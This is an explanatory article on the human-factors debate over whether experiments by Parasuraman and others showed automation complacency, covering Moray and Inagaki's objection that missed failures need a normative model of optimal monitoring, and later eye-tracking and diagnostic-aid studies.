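# The dispute over automation complacency between Moray and Inagaki and Raja Parasuraman

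## What did Parasuraman's experiments call complacency?

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that its failures may go unnoticed. Researchers have applied the term mostly to pilots and air traffic controllers, whose job includes watching equipment that rarely fails and stepping in when it does. In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and his co-workers ran a series of experiments that seemed to produce complacency in the laboratory. Neville Moray, a British-born psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, objected in 2000 that no experiment, including these, had shown complacency, because nobody had worked out how much monitoring would have been enough. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich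 Manzey replied in 2010.

People who supervise automation usually have other tasks as well. Pilots fly a course and manage fuel while automatic systems control other parts of the aircraft, and most of their checks on those systems find nothing wrong. The danger is that a system can fail without any obvious sign. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines DC-9 crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Investigators attributed this to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. They said the failure of the take-off warning system, which meant that no alarm sounded, contributed to the accident. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, follows the aviation researcher Charles Billings in blaming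 the accident partly on the crew's complacent reliance on the automation.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects incident reports, and its analysts use complacency as one of several categories for classifying the behaviour in them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the definition from the system's coding manual and credits it to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976). The manual defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition therefore covers a feeling and an unjustified belief as well as a lapse in watching, and an analyst who has only a written report has to infer most of this.

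Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 conference paper whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. He defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". According to Prinzel, Wiener thought the word appeared too often in incident reports and accident analyses to ignore, and he proposed that researchers start studying complacency to find countermeasures.

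### The first experiments found little

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, at the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical institute in Oklahoma City, were among the first to try. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring* (1982), they had 16 experienced controllers watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and press a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The other half expected a computer to correct it and were to act only if the computer failed, which it never did. The controllers who relied on the computer were somewhat slower to notice the deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group missed only one. Thackray and Touchstone thought that the arrangement might not have made anyone complacent, or that trained controllers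 might be able to stay attentive regardless.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, then used a task in which the automation did fail. Forty students watched 16 simulated aircraft on two flight paths, again for two hours. Their hardest job was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers across the screen. They also had to look out for a much easier signal, three Xs in place of an altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that flagged the same-altitude pairs. The experimenters warned this group that the aid would miss a few and that catching these was an important part of the task. The aid missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

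The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of 20 people), or 87.5%. Students working without the aid caught 36 of the same 40, or 90%. The aided students took longer to catch the first one, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1, but by the end of the session the gap had fallen to about two seconds and was no longer significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted roughly the reverse, that people would rely on the aid more as time went on. They suggested that the students took the role of backup seriously enough to stay alert, and cautioned against generalising from a short laboratory session to working systems that rarely fail.

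According to Prinzel, Parasuraman and his co-workers thought instead that the session was too short and that the students had too little else to do. Everything the students had to attend to was on the radar screen, and they did little except watch it. In the incident reports, complacency tended to come up when pilots had many functions to perform at once.

### Adding competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore gave people other things to do. Their 40 participants, spread over two experiments, used a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation from NASA that runs on a desktop computer. The experimenters used three of its tasks, which can all run on screen at the same time:

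- Steering: the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- Fuel management: the participant switches pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally cuts out.
- Gauges: four pointers, standing for temperature and pressure, wander around the middle of their scales, and the participant has to respond when one starts wandering around some other point.

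In the first experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer routine monitored the gauges. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the procedure in detail. The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred on the gauges at unpredictable moments. Normally the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

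The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it was constant and high, at 87.5% (14 of the 16), which left two failures per block for the person to catch. For others it was constant and low, at 56.25% (nine of the 16), which left seven. Some later accounts give the low figure as 52%, but the experimenters reported 56.25%. For the remaining participants, reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Each person did four sessions of three blocks. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters turned the automation off altogether, which let them see how people coped with a complete breakdown.

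The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel, since the gauges would be automated. But they also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. As reported, the instructions did not specify how much a missed gauge mattered compared with a spell of poor steering.

The experimenters expected constant reliability to matter because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an attitude to a device on first encountering it, and each similar encounter reinforces that attitude, so the person stops reconsidering it. On this view, automation that always behaves the same way should make people complacent even if it is far from perfect, while automation that keeps changing should keep them willing to reconsider. The experimenters therefore predicted that the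 two conditions would start out equal and then diverge.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of the automation failures, while those whose automation had variable reliability detected 82%. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every block after that. Even when the automation shut down completely and participants had to handle every malfunction themselves, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

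Several of the duller explanations do not fit. The participants with variable reliability were not trading speed for accuracy, because response times did not differ. Both groups had been about equally good at the gauges in practice, when they did everything by hand. Nor did the participants with variable reliability steer worse or manage the fuel worse, and this seems the most telling of the checks. If they caught more than twice as many failures at no cost to their other work, the people with constant reliability could presumably have done the same. (With 24 people spread over four reliability schedules, though, a small cost could easily have escaped notice.)

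To the experimenters' surprise, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant condition. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. This fits Langer's idea, and it means that the advantage of variable reliability did not come from giving participants more failures to practise on. It fits less well with the everyday picture of complacency, in which people relax because a machine is so good. Anyone who noticed that their automation was missing nearly half of the malfunctions would have had little reason to trust it.

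In the second experiment, participants monitored only the automated gauges, without the steering and fuel tasks. The difference between constant and variable reliability disappeared, and detection rates were about 97% or higher. This is stronger evidence for the role of competing work than the contrast with the radar study, where the students in Oklahoma City had 90 seconds to find each conflict and took 26 to 28 seconds on average to find the ones their aid had missed. A ten-second limit would probably have turned many of their detections into misses. In the gauge experiments, people could evidently read the gauges well, but they missed failures when they had other tasks and the automation's reliability was constant.

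### Rarer failures, and pilots

Even the "high" reliability of 87.5% is far below that of real cockpit automation. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still do damage with automation that worked 99% of the time or better, but this was an extrapolation. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 with *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, in which the automation failed only once per session. Only about half of the participants who also had to do the other flight tasks noticed the failure. Parasuraman's group also found the effect in experienced pilots, not just novices.

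It also doesn't seem to depend on where the gauges are. In a 1997 experiment that Prinzel summarises, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, on the reasonable guess that people were missing failures because the gauges sat off to one side. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still missed failures.

### From missed failures to poor monitoring

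In the 1993 experiments, complacency meant missing automation failures or being slow to notice them. Response times hardly differed in the first experiment, so the evidence of complacency there comes from the misses. The experimenters did not record where participants looked, as later researchers did with eye trackers, or measure how much each participant trusted the automation. The "self-satisfaction" in NASA's definition and the "low index of suspicion" in Wiener's are states of mind, which the experimenters brought in through Langer's theory to explain the scores.

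People caught nearly every failure when they had only the gauges to watch, so the participants were capable of the task, and they had instructions to catch whatever the automation missed. With steering and fuel to handle as well, people still caught most failures if the automation's reliability kept changing, and their other work did not measurably suffer. So when people whose automation had constant reliability caught only a third, the natural conclusion was that they had stopped checking the gauges as often as they should because they assumed the automation was taking care of them. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. They inferred inadequate monitoring from missed failures, and Moray and Inagaki would not accept that inference without a normative model, a calculation of how often an ideal operator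 would have looked.

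## Why did Moray and Inagaki say complacency had not been shown?

Moray and Inagaki set out their objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray took it further on his own in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). They did not dispute that people in Parasuraman's experiments had missed failures. They disputed that a miss is evidence of poor monitoring, because a person could monitor as well as the task allows and still miss some. (Their other complaint, that the word blames operators for bad design, does not depend on this.)

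Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, restate the argument before trying to meet it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, gives much the same reasoning without naming Moray. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can attend to only one source of information at a time, so every look at the gauges takes time from something else.
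2. Someone with other work to do should therefore look only occasionally at a source that rarely shows anything wrong.
3. A failure can come and go between those looks, so even an operator who monitors at the best possible rate will miss some.
4. A missed failure therefore does not show that the operator monitored too little.
5. Complacency means monitoring too little. To show it, a researcher has to work out the best sampling rate for the task and then find that the operator's actual rate was lower.

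Bagheri and Jamieson call the limit of one source at a time a conservative approximation. They cite Moray's estimate that experienced operators in real tasks spend at least half a second on each look. For beginners on the MATB they assume one second, so a person has 60 looks a minute to divide among steering, fuel and gauges.

The argument depends on other tasks competing for the operator's attention. An operator who only has to watch the gauges has time to check them before any failure can pass, so a miss would be fair evidence of inattention. An operator who also has to handle steering and fuel must check the gauges less often, and even a sensible pattern of checks may leave gaps long enough to miss a failure. Parasuraman's group found the missed failures under these conditions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise conclude that complacency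 occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The two sides largely agreed on when people miss failures but disagreed on whether those people were doing anything wrong.

SKYbrary adds that detection depends on how clearly a signal stands out from the noise and on how much evidence a person wants before acting. This could matter on the MATB, where pointers move even when nothing has failed. An operator might glance at a failing gauge, see the pointer in a position it often passes through, and move on. The SKYbrary article goes too far in treating detection as unrelated to sampling, since nobody can spot a failure on a gauge they never look at. But an operator can miss a failure while looking at the gauge as well as between looks, and a count of misses does not distinguish the two.

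### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical operators

Moray classified operators by comparing how often they look with the optimal rate. An operator who looks less often is complacent, one who looks more often is sceptical, and one who looks at the optimal rate is eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered".

These labels describe how a person monitors, regardless of what goes wrong during the session. A complacent operator can miss nothing through luck, and a eutactic one can still miss a failure that causes an accident. The sceptical operator has no real counterpart in the older definitions. Wiener described complacency as a "low index of suspicion", which suggests that more suspicion is better. Moray held that an operator can check the automation too much, catching more failures but doing worse overall because the checking takes time from other work.

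In the 1993 experiment, people with variable automation caught far more failures than people with constant automation. The people with constant automation may have been complacent, but the detection rates alone would also fit if they were eutactic and the people with variable automation were sceptical.

At least one later definition of complacency includes the idea of a standard. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". But they were developing a scale to measure people's general tendency towards complacency, and a score on such a scale can't be used to determine the optimal monitoring rate for a particular task.

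### What the best rate depends on

A hypothetical calculation shows why the optimum is hard to guess. Suppose that failures start at random moments and stay visible for ten seconds, as on the MATB. The operator glances at the gauge every T seconds, where T is at least 10, and each glance reveals any failure then visible. The chance of catching a failure is 10/T, so an operator who looks every 40 seconds catches a quarter of them.

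Let f be the number of failures per hour, L the loss from each miss, and g the cost of each glance, which is mainly the harm to other tasks while the operator looks away. The operator makes 3600/T glances an hour, so the hourly cost is:

fL(1 − 10/T) + 3600g/T

The term with L is the expected loss from missed failures, and the term with g is the cost of looking. The expression equals fL + (3600g − 10fL)/T, so looking more often lowers the cost only if 10fL is greater than 3600g, that is, if fL is greater than 360g. The operator should look every ten seconds if fL is above 360g and not at all if it is below.

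People with constant, high-reliability automation in 1993 faced 12 failures an hour. At that rate, looking at the gauge is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 30 glances. At one failure in ten hours, a miss has to be worse than 3,600 glances. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 glances and an operator never looks. This operator is complacent if the automation fails 12 times an hour and eutactic if it fails once in ten hours, though the behaviour is identical.

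The all-or-nothing answer assumes that every glance does the same harm to the steering. More realistically, an operator would use the quiet moments in the steering first, so each extra glance would do more harm than the one before. If the harm from an extra glance rises in proportion to the number already made that hour, the best number of glances is proportional to fL, the failure rate times the loss per miss, until the operator is looking every ten seconds and further glances add nothing. If the best rate at 12 failures an hour is one glance every 20 seconds, the ideal operator catches half of the failures. With the same loss per miss, the best rate at one failure an hour is one glance every four minutes, which catches about 4%. On these assumptions, even an ideal operator would detect a smaller share of failures as the automation became more reliable, so a falling detection rate is not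 enough to show complacency.

Nobody can do this calculation for the 1993 experiment without making up values for L and g, which is probably the plainest way to put Moray and Inagaki's complaint. The researchers knew how often the automation failed and how many failures people caught, but they had not set a value for a miss or a glance.

The calculation also doesn't settle whether to judge operators by the true failure rate or by the rate they could reasonably have inferred. When Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment, participants received no notice that they had missed a failure. In the illustration, someone facing 12 failures an hour and looking every 40 seconds would see about three of them and never learn of the other nine. That person could easily think the automation more reliable than it was, and check it only as often as would be right if it were that reliable. They would be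 complacent by the first standard, but perhaps not by the second. NASA's phrase "unjustified assumption" fits the second standard, since a person can be wrong about a machine for good reasons.

### The sampling theorem as a yardstick

Moray did propose a way to fix the optimum, using a result from communication engineering called the sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequency higher than some limit, its bandwidth, then samples taken at twice that frequency are enough to reconstruct it completely. A pointer whose fastest movement takes 20 seconds to complete a cycle has a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles per second, so an operator needs to look every ten seconds. Anyone who looks less often can miss a swing entirely or mistake a fast movement for a slow one. (If the operator can also read the pointer's speed at each look, half as many looks will do.)

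The number is appealing because a researcher can calculate it from the movement of the pointer, without deciding how bad a miss would be, and then compare it with eye-tracking records.

John Senders had already tested whether people monitor in this way. In a 1964 experiment, he had observers watch several gauges whose pointers moved at different rates. With practice, they looked more often at the faster gauges, roughly in line with bandwidth, though they tended to look at slow gauges somewhat more than the theorem requires and at fast ones somewhat less. This is decent evidence that trained people can adjust their sampling to the statistics of a display. It is weaker support for the theorem as a standard for pilots, because Senders's observers did not also have to fly an aircraft. When the displays matter about equally and an observer has little else to do, bandwidth is almost the only basis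 for deciding where to look.

Parasuraman and Manzey raised two objections to using the theorem more widely. One is that real displays seldom have a computable bandwidth. An experimenter who generates a pointer's movements knows their highest frequency, but much of what a pilot monitors does not move like that. A warning light switches abruptly between on and off, and an abrupt switch has no highest frequency.

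They also object that the theorem has no term for what the operator gives up by looking or for the value of what the operator sees. Under the theorem, two pointers that move alike need the same number of looks, even if one shows engine temperature and the other shows something trivial. This is a serious problem when the operator can't look often enough to cover every display. Suppose four gauges each need a look every ten seconds, for a total of 24 looks a minute, and the steering display needs another 48. If the operator can manage only 60, the theorem doesn't show which display to neglect.

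The theorem also does not quite match Moray and Inagaki's argument. They argued that reliable automation needs only occasional looks because it seldom fails, but the theorem does not include the failure rate. Applied to the pointer's movements, it would require frequent looks at a fast-moving gauge even if the automation behind it never failed. The operator also needs only to notice when something has gone wrong, not to reconstruct the pointer's whole course.

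These are good reasons to doubt that the sampling theorem gives the right sampling rate, but they do not make a missed failure stronger evidence of complacency. If the standard must account for costs and values as well as bandwidth, a researcher needs to specify more about the task before calling anyone complacent.

### An alternative that includes value

As a better candidate, Parasuraman and Manzey pointed to the SEEV model, which the aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed to predict where people look. The name stands for four influences on a person's attention to a particular area:

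- Salience: how strongly something there catches the eye, such as a flashing light.
- Effort: how far the person has to move their eyes or head to see it.
- Expectancy: how often the person expects to find new information there, which rises with bandwidth.
- Value: how useful the information is, given the importance of the task it serves.

Salience, expectancy and value make an operator more likely to look at a display, and effort makes a look less likely. With all four factors, the model predicts where real people look, and they may neglect an important gauge because it doesn't stand out or is awkwardly placed. To set a standard for an ideal operator, the analyst keeps only expectancy and value. The ideal operator looks wherever useful information is likely to appear, but must still account for the time each look takes from other displays.

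In the earlier illustration, expectancy largely corresponds to f, and value to L. SEEV can therefore justify looking less at reliable automation, which the sampling theorem alone cannot. But it predicts how people divide their attention between areas, so it is better for showing that someone gave the gauges too small a share than for determining how many looks an hour would have been enough. Analysts also have to assign the values themselves, often by ranking the tasks by importance, so two analysts who disagree about how much the gauges matter will disagree about who is complacent.

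Offering SEEV as an alternative concedes a good deal to Moray and Inagaki, because a better model of ideal attention is needed only if missed failures are not enough to show complacency.

### Looking without attending

Both standards are easiest to apply with an eye tracker, but Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1997 that participants still missed failures when the automated gauges were in view. They used the same kind of multi-task simulation but superimposed the gauges on the steering display, so participants could see the gauges while steering.

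An eye tracker would have had trouble distinguishing looks at the gauges from looks at the steering target. If a researcher simply counted looks, participants might have seemed to be sampling the gauges almost continuously. They would then be sceptical in Moray's terms even as they missed failures. This is a problem for his definition of complacency as a low sampling rate, at least if sampling means pointing one's eyes at something. A researcher could set a standard for attention instead, but attention is much harder to observe than gaze.

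With separate displays, participants might neglect the gauges because checking them means looking away from the steering task. The combined display nearly eliminated the need to look away, yet participants still missed failures, so eye movements cannot fully explain the neglect. However, switching attention between the tasks may also take effort, and an ideal operator would have to account for that too. The finding is evidence against using gaze as a measure, but it does not meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard.

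### Can researchers do without an optimum?

SKYbrary's article goes further than Moray and Inagaki did. It says the optimal sampling rate is very difficult to define, then treats under-sampling as impossible to establish. The first claim is fair for most real workplaces. But Moray and Inagaki were asking for a benchmark, and one can exist for a simplified task even if nobody can calculate one for a cockpit. Where there is no benchmark, the difficulty is mainly a problem for people who want to call an operator complacent, because they are making the accusation.

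A more promising reply is that a researcher can sometimes tell that people are below the optimum without knowing where the optimum is. The researcher need only find another way of monitoring that catches more failures without harming other work. The 1993 experiment comes close to this, since people with variable automation detected failures better, with no measurable harm to their other work. People with constant, low-reliability automation faced 42 failures an hour, while those with variable automation averaged 27. If the harm from missing a failure and the burden of looking were the same for everyone, people facing more failures should have looked more often, yet they caught far fewer. It is hard to see how both groups could have been eutactic.

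Moray and Inagaki could still reply that changing reliability may be a good reason to look more often, because past experience is then a poorer guide to what the automation will do next. They could also point out that the steering and fuel scores do not measure how hard people worked to keep them up. Most importantly, without eye-tracking records, even this comparison relies on sampling rates inferred from detection rates.

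## Have operators been shown to monitor less than they should?

Bagheri and Jamieson, at the University of Toronto, tried to answer this question for the gauge task itself. In 2004 they repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker, then calculated how an ideal operator would have divided their glances among the three tasks.

Twenty-four people who had never used the MATB each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. Using the reliability levels from the original experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson gave six of them automation with constant high reliability, six constant low reliability, and the other twelve automation that switched between the two every block. As in 1993, the constant high-reliability group missed the most failures. But the constant low-reliability group did about as well as the variable group, whereas in 1993 the low-reliability group had done as badly as the high-reliability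 group. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some detail of the procedure differed. The instructions may have been responsible, because Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the three tasks were equally important, while in 1993 the experimenters told people to focus on steering and fuel.

The eye tracker showed that the constant-high group also went longest between looks at the gauges. Parasuraman's team had only observed participants' eyes informally and noticed no major difference between groups. The new records make it harder to argue that everyone looked equally often and some people were just unlucky. But they don't show that the constant-high group looked too seldom, because the other groups might have been looking too often.

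### An ideal operator for the gauge task

To settle that, Bagheri and Jamieson needed to know how much each task suffers as looks at it become rarer. They scored each task by the share of the job left undone:

- Gauges: the share of automation failures missed.
- Steering: the share of time the aircraft spends outside its target area.
- Fuel: the share of time the tanks are outside their limits.

Performance loss is 1 if an operator never looks at a task and 0 if they look at it every second. For paces in between, the researchers had a few people look at one task at a fixed pace, set by a metronome, and recorded how badly they did. A smooth curve through these points gave the loss at any other pace.

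If x, y and z are the looks per second at gauges, steering and fuel, the ideal operator minimises

C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1

where each C is the cost curve for one task and the limit of 1 is the assumed maximum of one look per second. The solution is to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, at the steering every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

This supplies what the 1993 experiment lacked, a price for a missed failure in terms of the other tasks. Missing every failure is as bad as never having the aircraft on target, because the participants had heard that the tasks mattered equally. (The same optimum can't simply be applied to the people in 1993, who had heard something else.)

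By this standard, the constant-high group looked at the gauges too little. The cost of their gauge monitoring was significantly above the optimum, while the cost for people with variable automation was not. Every group also tended to look at the steering less, and the fuel more, than the ideal operator would.

That would seem to make the constant-high group complacent on Moray's definition. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it wasn't, because its monitoring got worse over the first three blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block was comparable to that of the other groups. They argued that complacency should instead develop as people spend longer with a reliable machine. The group also didn't report trusting the automation more than the other groups did, although with so few people a difference in trust could easily have gone undetected.

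The argument from improvement is not very convincing. In Moray's terms, someone who checks too rarely for the first hour is complacent for that hour, even if they improve later. The improvement does cast doubt on the usual explanation, that long experience of a reliable machine lulls people into checking less. These participants may not have known how often to check at first, and gradually learned.

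Their detection rate didn't recover along with their looking. This may be noise, since six people with two failures each had only 12 chances per block to detect a failure. Or they may have been looking at the gauges without taking in what they saw.

### Why reliability made no difference to the optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson's ideal operator looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds when the automation is 87.5% reliable and every 4.4 seconds when it is 56.25% reliable. This is surprising because Moray and Inagaki started from the idea that reliable automation needs less monitoring.

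The reason is that the model uses the share of failures missed, not the number. If failures occur at random, someone who looks at a given pace will miss about the same share whether there are two per block or seven. But missing one failure out of two counts as 0.5, while missing one out of seven counts as about 0.14. A single miss therefore counts three and a half times as much when the automation is more reliable. In the previous section's calculation, this amounts to raising the loss per miss just enough to cancel out the lower failure rate.

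This would be reasonable in some situations, for example if the rare failures were the more dangerous ones, but nothing in the gauge task suggests that they were. If the penalty for each miss were fixed, the ideal operator would look less often at the more reliable automation, and the constant-high group would come closer to the optimum. Whether they would reach it depends on the size of the penalty.

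Bagheri and Jamieson also noticed that a person who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would catch nearly all the malfunctions without automation, and would still do well at steering and managing fuel. They took this as a reason to doubt that the task needed automating. It is also a reason to doubt the optimal rate as a standard, because automation doesn't save people any looking if they must watch it as closely as they would watch the gauges without it.

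The only disadvantage of a look in the model is that the operator can't look somewhere else at the same time, so the ideal operator uses all 60 looks a minute whether or not they are needed. Looking every 4.3 seconds gives the operator at least two chances to see each ten-second failure. People could presumably look somewhat less often and do almost as well. Bagheri and Jamieson offered the figures as a reference point and not a target, since participants also had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. They acknowledged that they had fitted the curves to data from very few people, and that a real operator would check the fuel more often as a tank approached its limit.

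The Toronto study found that people monitored less than a calculated optimum, but that optimum depends on a scoring rule that Moray and Inagaki would have had good reason to reject.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers using an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft, and arranged for the aid to miss one. The controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. But Metzger and Parasuraman did not calculate how much monitoring would have been optimal. Even if every controller had followed the same sensible pattern of monitoring, some would have happened to look at the radar less while the conflict was developing, and they would have been the most likely to miss it.

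### Checking a diagnosis

Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin chose a task in which the right amount of checking is easier to define. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Participants could check this diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded what they had checked.

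For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. They measured complacency by how far participants fell short of checking them all. At some point the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and anyone who acted on it made a commission error, the term for following an automated aid's wrong recommendation.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people in this way. One group saw the aid give some wrong diagnoses during training, and the other only heard that it could fail. Both groups checked less than the full set of readings, but the first group checked more of it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants made a commission error.

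In another experiment that year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed one group to a different kind of failure during training. The aid stayed silent during two of ten faults, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. The other group's aid worked perfectly. After training, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it. Those who followed it had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the mistake.

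The silent failures did affect how people monitored when no alarm was on. Participants who had experienced them in training requested about 19 readings a minute in these periods, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the main session, 80% of the people without this experience did not notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those with it. At the next such failure the figures were 22% and 18%, so one silent failure seems to have been enough to make most people more watchful.

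People thus became more careful about the kind of failure they had already experienced. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more, and those who had seen missed alarms watched the system more between alarms. This looks like sensible learning, but they had also heard in advance that the aid could fail, and most apparently gave that warning less weight than their own experience.

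Monitoring between alarms is the part of the Berlin task most like watching the gauges in Parasuraman's experiments, but Bahner and colleagues had no optimal rate to compare it with. They could compare rates of 14 and 19 readings a minute with each other, but could not tell whether either was enough. They also found no significant difference in monitoring between the people who noticed the first silent failure and those who missed it. One might expect this if Moray and Inagaki were right that a miss is little evidence of how well someone was monitoring, although with so few participants the study could have failed to detect a real difference.

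### Errors after a complete check

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same kind of task with 88 students. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant difference.

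The shortfall in checking was much smaller this time. In the longer session, people without an earlier failure checked 92.0% of the necessary readings, and those with one checked 97.4%. If a fault needs three readings, someone who checks 92% skips about one reading in every four faults. The improvement may have more to do with skill than with the experimenters' warning always to check a diagnosis before confirming it. People in the earlier experiment had heard a similar warning, but everyone this time had passed a test of their ability to diagnose faults by hand.

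Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped something they needed to check, and the other five had looked at everything. The experimenters stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly, and three of those said the nitrogen flow was normal when the display had shown it well below normal. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

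This result is a problem for both sides. Five people made the mistake that complacency is supposed to cause even though they checked as thoroughly as the standard required, so an error is indeed poor evidence of too little sampling. But four of the five had apparently clicked on the readings without really taking them in, which most people would call complacent but a measure based on sampling would miss.

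### The 2010 answer

Parasuraman and Manzey cited the Berlin work in their reply to Moray and Inagaki. They agreed that showing complacency requires comparing what people do with a normative model, and conceded that most earlier studies had not done so. They argued that the Berlin experiments had made the comparison, and that a rational strategy alone could not explain why people failed to check everything they needed to.

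The concession covers Parasuraman's own experiments of 1993. The argument that follows it is harder to accept in full, because the Berlin standard is complete verification and the researchers did not account for the time and effort that checking takes. Their scale runs from 0, for checking nothing relevant, to 1, for checking everything, which counts as no complacency. Someone can therefore score as complacent or perfect, but never as sceptical in Moray's sense. If checking takes any time or effort, the best amount might be less than everything.

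A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose that the only penalty for a wrong repair is the minute it takes. By the first fault of the main session in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment, participants had seen eight or ten correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in n attempts, the chance that it happens on the next one is estimated as 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next diagnosis is wrong is then about one in 11, and a complete check would save five or six seconds on average. By the time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, participants had seen about 20 correct ones, and the expected saving had fallen to about 2.7 seconds.

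In a later version of the simulation, verifying most faults took two to four readings. If each reading took one second, as Bagheri and Jamieson assumed for a beginner's look, a complete check would have been worth the time at the start of the session, and by the end its benefit would have roughly equaled the time it took. This gives some support to Parasuraman and Manzey, since people skipped about 40% of the readings from the start, when checking them would have been worthwhile. Someone weighing time against benefit in this way should also have checked less as the first nine faults went by, but people did not noticeably do so. However, the early advantage of checking is only a few seconds, and time spent working out what a reading means could remove it.

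A minute's delay is also a strange penalty for a mistake in a spacecraft's air supply. If participants were meant to act as though lives depended on them, checking would be worth a few clicks even if the aid were wrong only once in thousands of diagnoses. The best reason for calling the shortfall complacency is probably that checking took little effort, participants knew the aid could be wrong, and the experimenters had told them to check it. This shows that they did less than they were asked to do, but not necessarily less than was optimal.

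The effort of checking an aid seems to have remained an issue in Berlin too. Manzey and colleagues predicted in 2012 that this effort would affect how carefully people check. Lazy people would behave that way, but so would people who sensibly weigh the effort against the benefits.

The Berlin standard applies after an alarm, when the operator has one diagnosis to check and a short list of the readings needed to verify it. Someone watching a machine that may fail silently has no such list and has to decide how often to look. Parasuraman and Manzey's paper describes defining normative models as a challenge for future research. The Berlin group had a usable model for verifying a diagnosis, but the closest thing to one for the kind of monitoring that started the dispute was the Toronto model, whose treatment of reliability is questionable.

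### Measuring complacency since 2010

Researchers who define complacency relative to an optimum, as Merritt and colleagues do, don't necessarily calculate that optimum, and some experimenters still infer excessive reliance from missed failures. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants looked for conflicts between simulated aircraft with two kinds of automation, one of which highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. Participants were worse at noticing that the more advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too. The researchers inferred that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. That may be true, but people who relied on it exactly as much as its record justified would also have done worse when it failed.

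## Does the word complacency blame the operator?

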